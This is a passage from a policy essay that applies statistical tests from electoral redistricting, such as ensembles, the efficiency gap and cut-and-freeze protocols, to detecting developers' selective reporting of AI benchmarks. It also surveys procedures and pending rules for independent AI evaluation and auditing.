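| Jowei Chen, for the plaintiffs | 10,000 | 3 in every map | None |
| Sean Trende, for the legislature ("Base") | 100,000 | Most often 8 | Nearly half had districts in disconnected pieces |
| Sean Trende, for the legislature ("Restricted") | 100,000 | Mostly 5 or 6 | About 42% had districts in disconnected pieces |
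| ALARM, a project of academic researchers | 6,000 | – | Followed an earlier law that the court had struck down |

The voters' law required mapmakers to divide as few counties as practicable. Trende's program ignored the boundaries of several counties, including Salt Lake County, where most of Utah's Democrats live. The more often his maps divided counties, the less likely they were to include a Democratic district. His ensembles therefore made a map with four Republican districts look more normal than it was. The largest ensemble was not the most reliable, and an expert can influence the verdict by choosing the program's rules.

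Another of the legislature's experts objected that Chen's ensemble kept producing a district in northern Salt Lake County. Chen answered that this followed from the rules, because two towns in the south of the county extend into the next county, and keeping them whole pulls the southern part away from the north. The Utah Third Judicial District Court accepted this explanation. It found that Map C was more Republican than over 99% of Chen's maps and replaced it with one of the plaintiffs' maps. The judge also relied on the fact that Trende had drawn Map C with voting data on the screen, although the law forbade favouring a party.

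In federal court, evidence of a partisan motive can now help a state defend its map. Texas redrew its districts in 2025 to gain up to five Republican seats, and California responded with a map meant to gain five Democratic ones. California's Republicans could not challenge that aim in federal court, so they argued that the map illegally favoured Latino voters. In January 2026, a panel of judges rejected the claim two to one because the evidence of partisan motives was "overwhelming", according to Roll Call's *Court rejects challenge to California’s new congressional map* (2026). The Supreme Court allowed the Texas map in December 2025 and the California map two months later. KIOS's *The Supreme Court lets California use its new, Democratic-friendly congressional map* (2026) reports that three justices had described the reason for both maps as "partisan advantage pure and simple".

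The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), where the six-justice majority treated partisan advantage, like compact districts, as an aim that federal law permits. People who challenge a map as racially discriminatory under the Voting Rights Act often present alternative maps as evidence. They must now draw these alternatives without using race, and the alternatives must achieve all of the state's lawful goals, including its political ones, as well as the real map does.

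Computer-drawn maps can still support such a claim. The majority gave an example in which a state's own criteria produce many maps with districts where a minority group is in the majority. If the state rejects all of them without a legitimate reason, a court can infer that race was the motive. But the comparison maps have to be drawn to meet the state's partisan target, whereas in Utah they had to be drawn without one. The same map could therefore look extreme in a state court and ordinary in a federal one, even if both courts used the same votes and software.

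## Do the tests for electoral maps work on AI evaluations?

An ensemble test can work on an AI evaluation if the analyst has every model's score on every test in the candidate pool and a defensible rule for which partitions to compare. Outsiders seldom have either. Simpler measures, such as the efficiency gap, rarely fit AI evaluations.

No published study appears to have used a redistricting test on an AI evaluation, so this comparison is new analysis, not an established method. The closest published work, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of cheating. It treats datasets as voters and models as candidates, and compares training on a dataset to bribing a voter. It calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first. On a suite of 24 tasks, the median across 4,507 models was 13 tasks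 if the leaderboard averages scores, and 22 if it ranks models by how often they beat one another. Favourable selection is more like redrawing a map than bribing voters, because it changes the overall result without changing any individual score. *Deploying Trustworthy AI in the Courtroom* also connects the two fields, but its subject is the use of AI in redistricting cases.

### Matching the parts

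| Electoral map | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Voters | Test items, or whole benchmarks |
| The map | The partition into tests that count and tests that do not |
| Legal rules for districts | Rules for an admissible partition, such as size and coverage |
| Past votes in every precinct | Every model's score on every test, including the omitted ones |
| Seats won | The published average, lead or rank |

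A mapmaker must put every voter in some district, so they can weaken a vote but not discard it. A developer can leave out a test, which is more like choosing which precincts to count.

### The ensemble test on ten task families

Models A and B tie over ten task families. A computer can list all 252 ways to choose five of those families and give each choice the same weight, so an ensemble test of the two models does not need a random sample.

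| A's average lead over B | Sets with at least that lead | Share of all sets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 | 0.8% |
| 18 points | 4 | 1.6% |
| 16 points | 8 | 3.2% |
| 14 points | 14 | 5.6% |
| 10 points | 36 | 14.3% |
| Any lead | 114 | 45.2% |

The published lead of 20 points has a p-value of 0.008, so the test flags the choice as unusually favourable.

A more cautious developer could pass the test and still turn a tie into a clear win by picking one of the six sets that give A a lead of exactly 14 points. That lead has a p-value of 0.056, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* (2022) cites earlier work showing that people can also manipulate a rule against outlier maps.

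Chikina and colleagues' test, which is based on small changes to the enacted map, also works for benchmarks. Here, a small change means swapping one published family for an omitted one. Of the 25 possible swaps, 24 reduce A's lead. The other, between families 5 and 6, leaves it unchanged because the models tie on both.

The result depends on the measure, as Clark and colleagues found with maps. If the analyst counts the families that A wins instead of averaging its lead, six of the 252 sets do at least as well as the published one, and the p-value rises to 0.024. The mean-median difference would reveal nothing, because A's leads in families 1 to 5 are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, which have a mean and a median of 20.

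Sets of benchmarks are easier to sample than maps, because a computer can draw each one independently. Often it can list them all. A developer that publishes eight of 20 benchmarks has chosen from 125,970 possible sets. For larger pools, the analyst can draw *N* random sets, count the number *g* that favour the developer at least as much as the published one, and calculate

*p* = (*g* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

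*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses this formula to test whether models need the pictures to answer a benchmark's questions about images. On 20.2% of the questions, seeing the picture did not improve the models' combined accuracy. The study then shuffled the scores obtained without pictures among the questions, moving all the models' scores together to preserve the similarities between models. The share averaged 17.0% across 999 shuffles and never reached 20.2%, so the p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 draws.

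*Benchmark^2* (2026) also uses random draws, but to measure reliability. It draws 100 samples of a benchmark's questions and checks how closely the resulting rankings agree. Close agreement means that the rankings depend little on which of the benchmark's questions are used, but it does not show whether somebody picked the benchmark because of its results.

### Why the efficiency gap rarely fits

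The efficiency gap, which counts wasted votes, makes sense for an AI evaluation only if a threshold turns many answers into a single win or loss. An average score has no equivalent of a wasted vote, because each extra correct answer raises the average by the same amount, whichever question it answers.

Suppose a certification scheme has 500 items in five categories of 100, and a system passes a category if it gets more than half of the items right. A system with 250 correct answers would pass four categories if those answers were split 55, 55, 55, 55 and 30, but only one if they were split 45, 45, 45, 45 and 70. Whoever sorts the items into categories could therefore change the outcome without leaving out any items. The efficiency gap would be 30% in the system's favour in the first case and 30% against it in the second.

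Even here, the formula depends on the electoral assumption that a party with half the votes should get half the seats. There is no reason a system that answers half the items correctly should pass half the categories, and a safety regulator might want it to pass none.

Missing results also make these tests harder to apply. *Gerrymandering metrics* (2018) points out that analysts who calculate the efficiency gap have to estimate the votes in uncontested races, which opposing experts can dispute. A benchmark that a developer leaves out is like an uncontested race, but there are usually many more omitted benchmarks than uncontested races.

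### Reported and unreported benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) came closest to running an ensemble test on real AI results. An appendix examines whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. Google DeepMind, one of those developers, funded the study and employs two of the researchers.

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so comparing average scores would mean little. Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that

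score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

They classed a benchmark as reported if any of eight large developers had published a result on it. To keep the reported and unreported groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They chose the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with results for the most models, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To give the two sets of estimates a common zero point, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and they repeated the analysis with different anchors.

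On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they split the benchmarks at random into two equal groups, 100 times for each anchor. Many random splits produced a difference as large. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the study found no significant evidence that developers had optimised for the benchmarks they report or reported results strategically.

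That is only weak evidence that developers do not select favorable benchmarks, because with 19 benchmarks the test could detect only a large effect. The 0.12-unit difference that it could not distinguish from chance is almost as big as the estimated 0.14-unit gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3. The ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another.

The design also misses the choices made in any single announcement. If A's developer reports families 1 to 5 and B's developer reports families 6 to 10, all ten count as reported, leaving no unreported group to compare them with, even though each developer has turned a tie into a 20-point lead. A developer could also report a benchmark for one model and drop it for the next, and the study would still class that benchmark as reported. Because the estimates average over all models, including rivals' models, they dilute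 any advantage a developer gains for its own.

A sharper test would examine one announcement at a time, comparing the model's lead over its rivals on the published benchmarks with its lead on random sets of the same number of benchmarks.

### The scores that only the developer has

That test needs scores on the omitted benchmarks, and most of them are not public. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores, which fill 10.3% of a table of 354 model versions and settings by 148 benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) also used independent leaderboards, but at first filled only 7.6% of a table of 188 models by 316 benchmarks. Dropping the models and benchmarks with the fewest results left a smaller table that was 23.3% full.

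An analyst might try to predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table, with a typical error of 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

This is good enough to help decide whether an expensive test is worth running, but not to detect favourable selection. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check their predictions only against published scores. If developers withhold scores that are worse than expected, the method has not been tested on the kind of score it would need to predict. Lin and Lin's analyses have the same limit, because they use only reported scores.

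Using predicted scores could even hide the selection. A simple method fitted only to A's and B's results on families 1 to 5 would predict that A leads by about 20 points on the other families too. Almost every random set would then appear to give A a lead of about 20 points, so the published set would look ordinary.

The better solution is to run the missing tests. Anyone with enough money can do this for a released model on public benchmarks. If the model is unreleased or the benchmark is private, the analyst depends on the developer.

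### Which sets belong in the comparison?

AI evaluation has no agreed equivalent of the legal rules for drawing districts. *Making Intelligence* (2022) describes the space of possible tasks as extremely large and possibly infinite, so the pool of possible evaluation sets has no natural boundary either.

The result can depend on the analyst's rules, as it did with the competing ensembles in Utah. Suppose A's developer says that it reports only automatically graded tests and that only families 1 to 6 have them. Two of the six possible sets of five families then give A a 20-point lead, so the p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.33. If only families 1 to 5 have automatic grading, the published set is the only one allowed and the test has nothing to compare it with. An outsider can check the developer's claim about grading, but must still judge whether it justifies ignoring half of the pool.

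Related benchmarks can distort the pool as well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation in scores among models tested on the same benchmarks, although the tables behind this figure were small (one covered 13 benchmarks and six models). A list of 133 benchmarks therefore contains far fewer than 133 independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose the analyst's pool includes three extra versions of family 1, and A leads by 40 points on each. There are now 1,287 ways to choose five of the 13 families, and 219 of them give A a lead of at least 20 points, for a p-value of 0.17. The published set no longer looks unusual, although neither model has changed. A developer that creates its own benchmarks could fill the pool with tests like these.

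One remedy is to make similar benchmarks share weight. Lin and Lin judge similarity from the benchmarks' written descriptions. When they added copies of existing benchmarks to the table, models moved by an average of 1.95 ranks under equal weighting and 0.63 under theirs. Their method could do worse than equal weighting when models reported different benchmarks, because a group of related benchmarks counted for less than intended in the score of a model that reported only some of them. Calculating the weights separately for each model fixed this. In the pool of 13 families, an analyst could treat the four versions of family 1 as a single choice, which would restore the original p-value.

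### When the model really is specialised

*Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) treats an electoral map's extreme result, compared with a neutral ensemble, as evidence of the mapmaker's intent. This inference is weaker for AI developers because they build the model as well as choosing the tests, whereas a mapmaker can't change the voters. A company that cares about programming will train its model to program and then report programming tests. Its choice of tests would look suspicious even if nobody had seen a score before making it.

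Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their general capability would predict. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies had optimised for different skills.

An analyst can allow for specialisation by comparing the reported benchmarks only with others in the same speciality. If a developer advertises a programming model and reports five of ten programming benchmarks, the right comparison is with the other sets of five that could be drawn from those ten. This would show whether the developer picked the programming benchmarks that most favour its model, but it would not justify a claim that the model is better in general.

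### The 23 missing programming tasks again

OpenAI's omission of 23 tasks from SWE-bench Verified shows how a random baseline can mislead. GPT-5's later score on all 500 tasks suggests it solved only about seven of the 23. If OpenAI had removed 23 tasks at random, GPT-5 would have solved about 17 of them on average, and seven or fewer in only about one draw in 57,000. In a naive ensemble test, this would count as overwhelming evidence of favourable selection.

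But OpenAI gave a technical reason for removing the tasks and did not claim to have picked them at random. Tasks with awkward software requirements may also be harder for a model to solve, so a purely technical rule could have produced the same pattern.

Changes made for a good reason can greatly affect results. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark on which the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers corrected flawed questions. A random change of the same size might have had much less effect, but that would not make the corrections suspect.

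A better comparison for OpenAI's list is the 16 tasks that Epoch AI left out and the 11 that Anthropic left out when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If OpenAI's and Epoch AI's lists were unrelated, they would share fewer than one task on average, and four or more less than 1% of the time, so a large overlap would support the technical explanation. The tasks that only OpenAI excluded would deserve a closer look, especially if rival models solved many of them and GPT-5 did not.

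A small overlap between the tasks that different evaluators leave out would not prove bad faith, because evaluators use different computers. A large overlap would show that the tasks are hard to run, but not that scores with and without them are comparable.

### Audit samples

Audits of hiring tools fit the electoral comparison better than benchmark scores do. The four-fifths rule turns a group of records into a pass or a fail, much as an election turns a district into a win or a loss. A company can therefore change the result by regrouping records without leaving any out. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, pooling two sets of records that each failed produced a pass.

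New York's rules also partly define the admissible partitions. In the earlier example of ten employers with the same tool, each could choose from 512 pools. A regulator with all the records could calculate each pool's lowest impact ratio. If the published pool were among the five most favourable, the p-value would be at most 5/512, or about 0.01.

The regulator should keep each employer's records together when forming these pools, because the company is choosing between employers, not individual applicants. If the company had picked individual records for the auditor, the right comparison would be with random samples of records, as in Lafargue and colleagues' proposed check.

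The test can show very little when there are few employers. An employer that can either use its own records or pool them with one other employer's has only two options, so even the better one has a p-value of 0.5. An employer could also get a low p-value innocently, for example by pooling its records only with those of companies hiring for similar jobs.

### Red-team scopes

The electoral comparison works least well for red teams. Past votes show how a precinct would have affected a different district, but nobody knows what testers would have found in an area they did not examine.

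A limited version of the test is possible if there are records of earlier failures. Suppose a previous model failed in six of twelve risk areas, and the developer chooses four areas for the next exercise, none of them among those six. Only 15 of the 495 ways to choose four areas avoid all six, so a random choice would do so about 3% of the time.

Random choice is a lenient standard. OpenAI says it gives priority to areas where earlier models caused problems, and a developer that did the same should include more of the six areas than chance would. A developer that left them out might still have a good reason, such as having already fixed and retested the faults in all six. Records of old failures cannot show whether the scope covers the areas where the new model is most likely to fail.

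## Who should choose the tests, and by what procedure?

To show that a developer picked its tests because of their results, an outsider usually needs scores or records that only the developer has. It can be easier to limit the developer's freedom to choose tests beforehand. There are at least five ways to do this, and an evaluator can combine them.

| Procedure | What it prevents | Main cost or weakness | Evidence |
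|---|---|---|---|
| Committing in advance | Picking tests after seeing the results | The developer may already know where its model is strong | Experience with medical trials |
| Random draw by an outsider | Picking tests for any reason | Small draws can mislead, and somebody must define the pool | Probability theory |
| Hidden tests | Training only for the tests that count | Outsiders cannot inspect the tests | Theory and simulations |
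| Divided choice | One side controlling the partition | Both sides must be well informed | Theorems about electoral maps |
| Assigned auditors with independent pay | Auditors trying to please the company that hires them | Somebody must run the system, with enough qualified auditors | A large randomised experiment |

### Committing in advance

A developer that commits in advance publishes its plan before it has any results. The plan should cover the tests, the model version, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and a rule for exclusions. For example, the developer might drop any task whose reference solution fails on its computers. Afterwards the developer reports every planned result. It can add newer benchmarks if it labels them as unplanned.

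A developer that wants to hide its plan from competitors can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan. Nobody can work out the plan from the code, but once the developer releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the plan has not changed. A hash does not prove that there was only one plan. A's developer could publish a hash for each of the 252 ways to choose five families, wait for the scores, and then release only the plan that names families 1 to 5. A public register that opened every plan after a fixed period would reveal the other 251.

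Committing to tests in advance does not stop a developer from using what it already knows to choose them. If the previous version of model A was also strong in families 1 to 5, the developer could commit to those five before testing the new version and still publish a 20-point lead.

Medicine has the most experience with registering studies in advance, which researchers have done for many clinical trials since about 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Registration may explain much of the drop, but ordinary care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

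Somebody also has to compare the results with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Trial researchers had departed from their plans even though the journals' editors and readers had access to them.

### Drawing the tests at random

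A random draw prevents a developer from exploiting its knowledge of the model, even if it knows every score. It could work like this:

1. The developer and an outside evaluator agree on a pool of tests and the number to draw. They publish both, along with the program that will make the draw.
2. They name a public random number that does not exist yet, such as the result of a particular future lottery.
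3. When the number appears, the evaluator enters it into the program as the seed. Anyone else can do the same and will get the same tests.
4. The evaluator runs those tests and publishes all the results.

If the evaluator draws five of the ten families this way, A's average lead over all possible draws is zero, which is the right answer. But any single draw can miss. The standard deviation of the lead is

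√(600/5 × 5/9) ≈ 8.2 points

where 600 is the variance of the gaps between the two models and 5/9 is the correction for drawing half of a small pool. The chance that A gets its 20-point lead falls to 0.8%, but one model or the other will lead by at least ten points in two draws out of seven.

The evaluator can reduce this error without adding tests by first grouping similar families. Suppose the families form five pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), such as algebra with geometry. If the evaluator draws one family from each pair, the standard deviation falls to 2 points, and neither model can lead by more than 4 points. The evaluator should form the pairs by subject or from older models' results, without looking at how A and B scored.

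The first draw has to be binding, because if A's developer could ask for ten independent draws and publish only one, it would have a 79% chance of finding a lead of at least ten points.

The developer could also try to influence the pool from which the tests are drawn. If it added three near-copies of family 1, A's average lead over the 13 families would be 9.2 points, and so would its expected lead in a fair draw. With a draw, people would therefore argue about the choice of pool instead of the choice of tests, but they can settle the pool once for many models.

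### Hiding the tests from developers

Developers can train for the tests in a public pool even if they do not know which ones the evaluator will draw. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems but none of ten recent ones. This suggests it had memorised the older ones.

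Secrecy also has a less obvious benefit. A developer that knows which subjects will count can neglect the others, even if it never sees a question. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from Stanford and Harvard, model this as a game with three moves:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks.
2. The developer builds the model that it expects to score best.
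3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

The evaluator wants models that do well on everything society needs, but the evaluator and the developer each know about only some of the relevant tasks, and the developer often knows about more. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks that leaves some out, the developer has no reason to work on the missing ones. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best model for society.

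One proposal is for the evaluator to keep its list of tasks secret and draw one at random. The developer's best response is then to maximise its average score over all the tasks it thinks might come up. Suppose there are ten families of tasks and the evaluator has tests for only five, but the developer believes all ten are equally likely to be tested. The developer will then work on all ten, including the five that the evaluator could not have tested.

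The result depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4 × *B* × *D*

where *B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a task. *D* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance. Since the loss can never exceed *B* anyway, the guarantee is useful only if *D* is below one quarter.

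The developer also learns from each published test. If five rounds in a row draw from families 1 to 5, it will start to suspect that the evaluator has no others, because this would happen only one time in 32 if all ten families were equally likely. In the paper's model of learning, a pool of 400 tasks loses its useful guarantee after 13 rounds if the evaluator reveals ten per round. The remedy is to keep adding tests in neglected areas, for example after users report failures that no benchmark predicted.

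*Strategic Evaluation* reports a simulation based on the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These results were used to estimate which of eight underlying skills each question required. The simulated pool had 400 tasks, but the evaluator knew of only 90, which required just four of the skills. The developer had a limited budget to divide among all eight skills.

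Drawing the tasks in secret led the developer to build a model close to the best possible one for society, provided the developer knew of tasks covering all eight skills and could practise on enough of them. Publishing a list did not have this effect, however many of the evaluator's tasks it included. In a second simulation with 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its list, and grew faster if the evaluator revealed more tasks each time. If the evaluator did correct the list, the loss rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

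The experiment involved no real developers, so it shows that the theory is consistent but not that companies would respond this way. Corrections may also be slow in practice. HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Good incentives can also conflict with accurate measurement. The paper gives a formula for the number of tasks to draw in each round:

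*σρF* / (√(*ρF*) − *σ*)

Here *F* is the number of tasks in the pool, *ρ* is the share of its sampling that the evaluator corrects each round, and *σ* is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the answer is about two tasks. The average of two such scores has a standard error of 21 percentage points, which is far too large for comparing leading models.

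Hidden tests give the evaluator much of the power that the developer had. In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues warn that a firm that makes secret tests and also sells services to developers might shape the tests to suit its clients. They recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The owner of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, for example, keeps the questions secret before the exam but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

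AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams. An evaluator who uses a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, where the company could record it. The US standards institute NIST avoided this in its tests of face recognition by running the vendors' software on photographs that the vendors never received. Secrecy also fails if a developer has access to the questions, as OpenAI had for most of FrontierMath. Even if a test stays secret, a developer can advertise only its best scores unless the evaluator publishes them all.

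### Dividing the choice between opponents

Two people can share a cake fairly without a neutral judge if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017), in *A Partisan Districting Protocol with Provably Nonpartisan Outcomes*, adapted this idea to electoral maps. Their protocol, "I cut, you freeze", has these steps:

1. The first party draws a complete map with the required number of districts.
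2. The second party chooses one district and freezes it, so that nobody can change it again. It then redraws all the others.
3. The first party freezes one of the redrawn districts and redraws the rest.
4. The parties continue taking turns until they have frozen every district.

Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent chooses which of the districts it draws become final. If a party draws one district that suits it very well, the other party can choose a different one.

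Pegden and colleagues worked out what happens if both parties play perfectly and geography does not limit them. In a state with many districts, a party with a share *α* of the vote wins a share of the seats equal to

2*α*² if *α* is at most ½, and 1 − 2(1 − *α*)² if it is more

The table compares this with letting one party draw the whole map.

| Party's share of the vote | Seats under "I cut, you freeze" | Seats if it draws the map alone | Seats if its opponent does |
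|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 60% | 0% |
| 40% | 32% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | Up to 100% | As low as 0% |
| 60% | 68% | 100% | 20% |

The larger party still gets more than its proportional share, but the outcome depends much less on who draws first. In the earlier example of five districts and a tied vote, a party that drew the map alone won four seats. Under the protocol the seats would split three to two.

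The protocol also limits packing. Suppose a particular group has as many voters as one district, and one party wants to put them all in the same district. Pegden and colleagues prove that the other party can prevent any district from containing more than 2/√*n* of the group, where *n* is the number of districts. With 100 districts, that is 20%. Unlike the proof about seats, this one takes geography into account and requires connected districts. But with four districts or fewer, the limit is 100% or more and gives no protection.

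Mixon and Villar object in *Utility Ghost* (2018) that the first party has a large advantage when there are few districts. With two, the second party can freeze only one of the districts it receives, which also fixes the other, so the first party draws the whole map. Mixon and Villar found seven ways to divide New Hampshire's ten counties between its two congressional districts so that both were connected and had roughly similar populations. With the votes from the nearly tied 2016 presidential election, six of the maps gave each party one seat and one gave both to the Democrats, who could choose that map if they went first.

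Mixon and Villar propose an alternative in which the parties take turns assigning one small area at a time to a district. In New Hampshire, this avoids the lopsided map whichever party starts. They also prove that, without geographical limits, two parties with equal votes win equal numbers of seats if the number of districts is even and each district has enough voters.

A version for test pools would have to allow for leaving tests out. The simplest is closer to the original cake-cutting procedure. A's developer divides the ten families into two sets of five, and B's developer chooses which set counts. A's leads on the two sets must average to its lead over the whole pool, which is zero. If A's developer puts families 1 to 5 together, B's developer will choose the other set, where B wins by 20 points. A's developer therefore does best to make two balanced sets, such as families 1, 2, 5, 9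 and 10 against the rest, and the published result is a tie.

This works if both sides know roughly how both models perform. If only A's developer knows, B's developer can protect itself by choosing by coin toss, which gives an average lead of zero however A's developer divided the families. But if A's developer divides the families blindly and B's developer knows the scores, B will lead by 6.6 points on average.

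The two sides also need opposite interests. Rival companies have them when they compare programming scores, but they might both be happy to drop a safety test that both their models would fail. For safety tests, the second player should be a regulator or an independent critic, and some tests should be compulsory. "I cut, you freeze" itself would work only if the evaluation sorts items into categories and counts the categories passed, and if the players know in advance which items the system gets right.

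### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a company for work have a reason to tell it what it wants to hear. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

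Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
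3. Independent technicians returned to some plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had technicians repeat measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air), but the real figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

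Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better firms. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a falsely favorable report.

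The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether random assignment would have worked without the independent pay or the repeat measurements. It was also easier to check than AI audits often are, because a technician can return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant, whereas two competent AI evaluators may disagree about which dangers to test for. Randomly assigning auditors to AI companies would reduce the pressure on auditors to please the companies, but would not help much if the companies still set the scope.

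### What current rules require

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check whether each company's safety controls work. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate the audit's scope.

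According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by the January date. An auditor hired in December could start work before the company has settled the standards it will be audited against.

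Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has chosen its first assessors, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Zvi considers all four credible and their projects worthwhile, but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR will set its own priorities within a single large training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI agreed to a narrower project, so before the work began, OpenAI had already affected what METR could find.

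The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes somewhat further. Developers of the most capable models commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer still appoints the evaluator, but under the Act itself the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

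Several bills before the US Congress would give the government a larger role. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three in the table, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the fourth.

| Bill | Who would test or assess the models | What the government could do |
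|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Require changes before release |

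The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the largest developers hire their own assessors from organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. It defined those developers as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, according to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Representative Lori Trahan, who introduced the bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, outlined a revised version in November but had not published the text by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

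A licence can keep out unqualified assessors, but Gujarat's regulator had also approved the auditors who reported false readings. If developers may choose among licensed organisations, the organisations will still compete to please them. The original version of the bill addressed some of this with rules on conflicts of interest and an annual government review of the assessors' independence. Having the Commerce Department assign assessors and pay them from a fund would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

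### Objections on cost, secrecy and security

Assessments can be costly partly because of delays. The newsletter writer amuse fears that a few licensed assessors would become a bottleneck, and that new companies might run out of money while they waited. The original FRONTIER Act's thresholds would exempt small companies from the continuing assessments, and its annual government review would also check for shortages of assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five leading labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. But the agency would need enough staff to keep up with every major release. The American AI Security Act limits delay by allowing a release if the government misses its review deadline, which is normally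 30 days but can be extended by another 30.

Several of the procedures take little work compared with an audit. A developer can publish a plan or accept a random draw without running more tests than before. Hidden tests take more work because somebody has to keep writing new ones.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. OpenAI says that its rules for outside assessors balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Its agreement with Apollo partly addresses this problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangements would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted, and that they fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive,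 Sam Altman, had promised in September.

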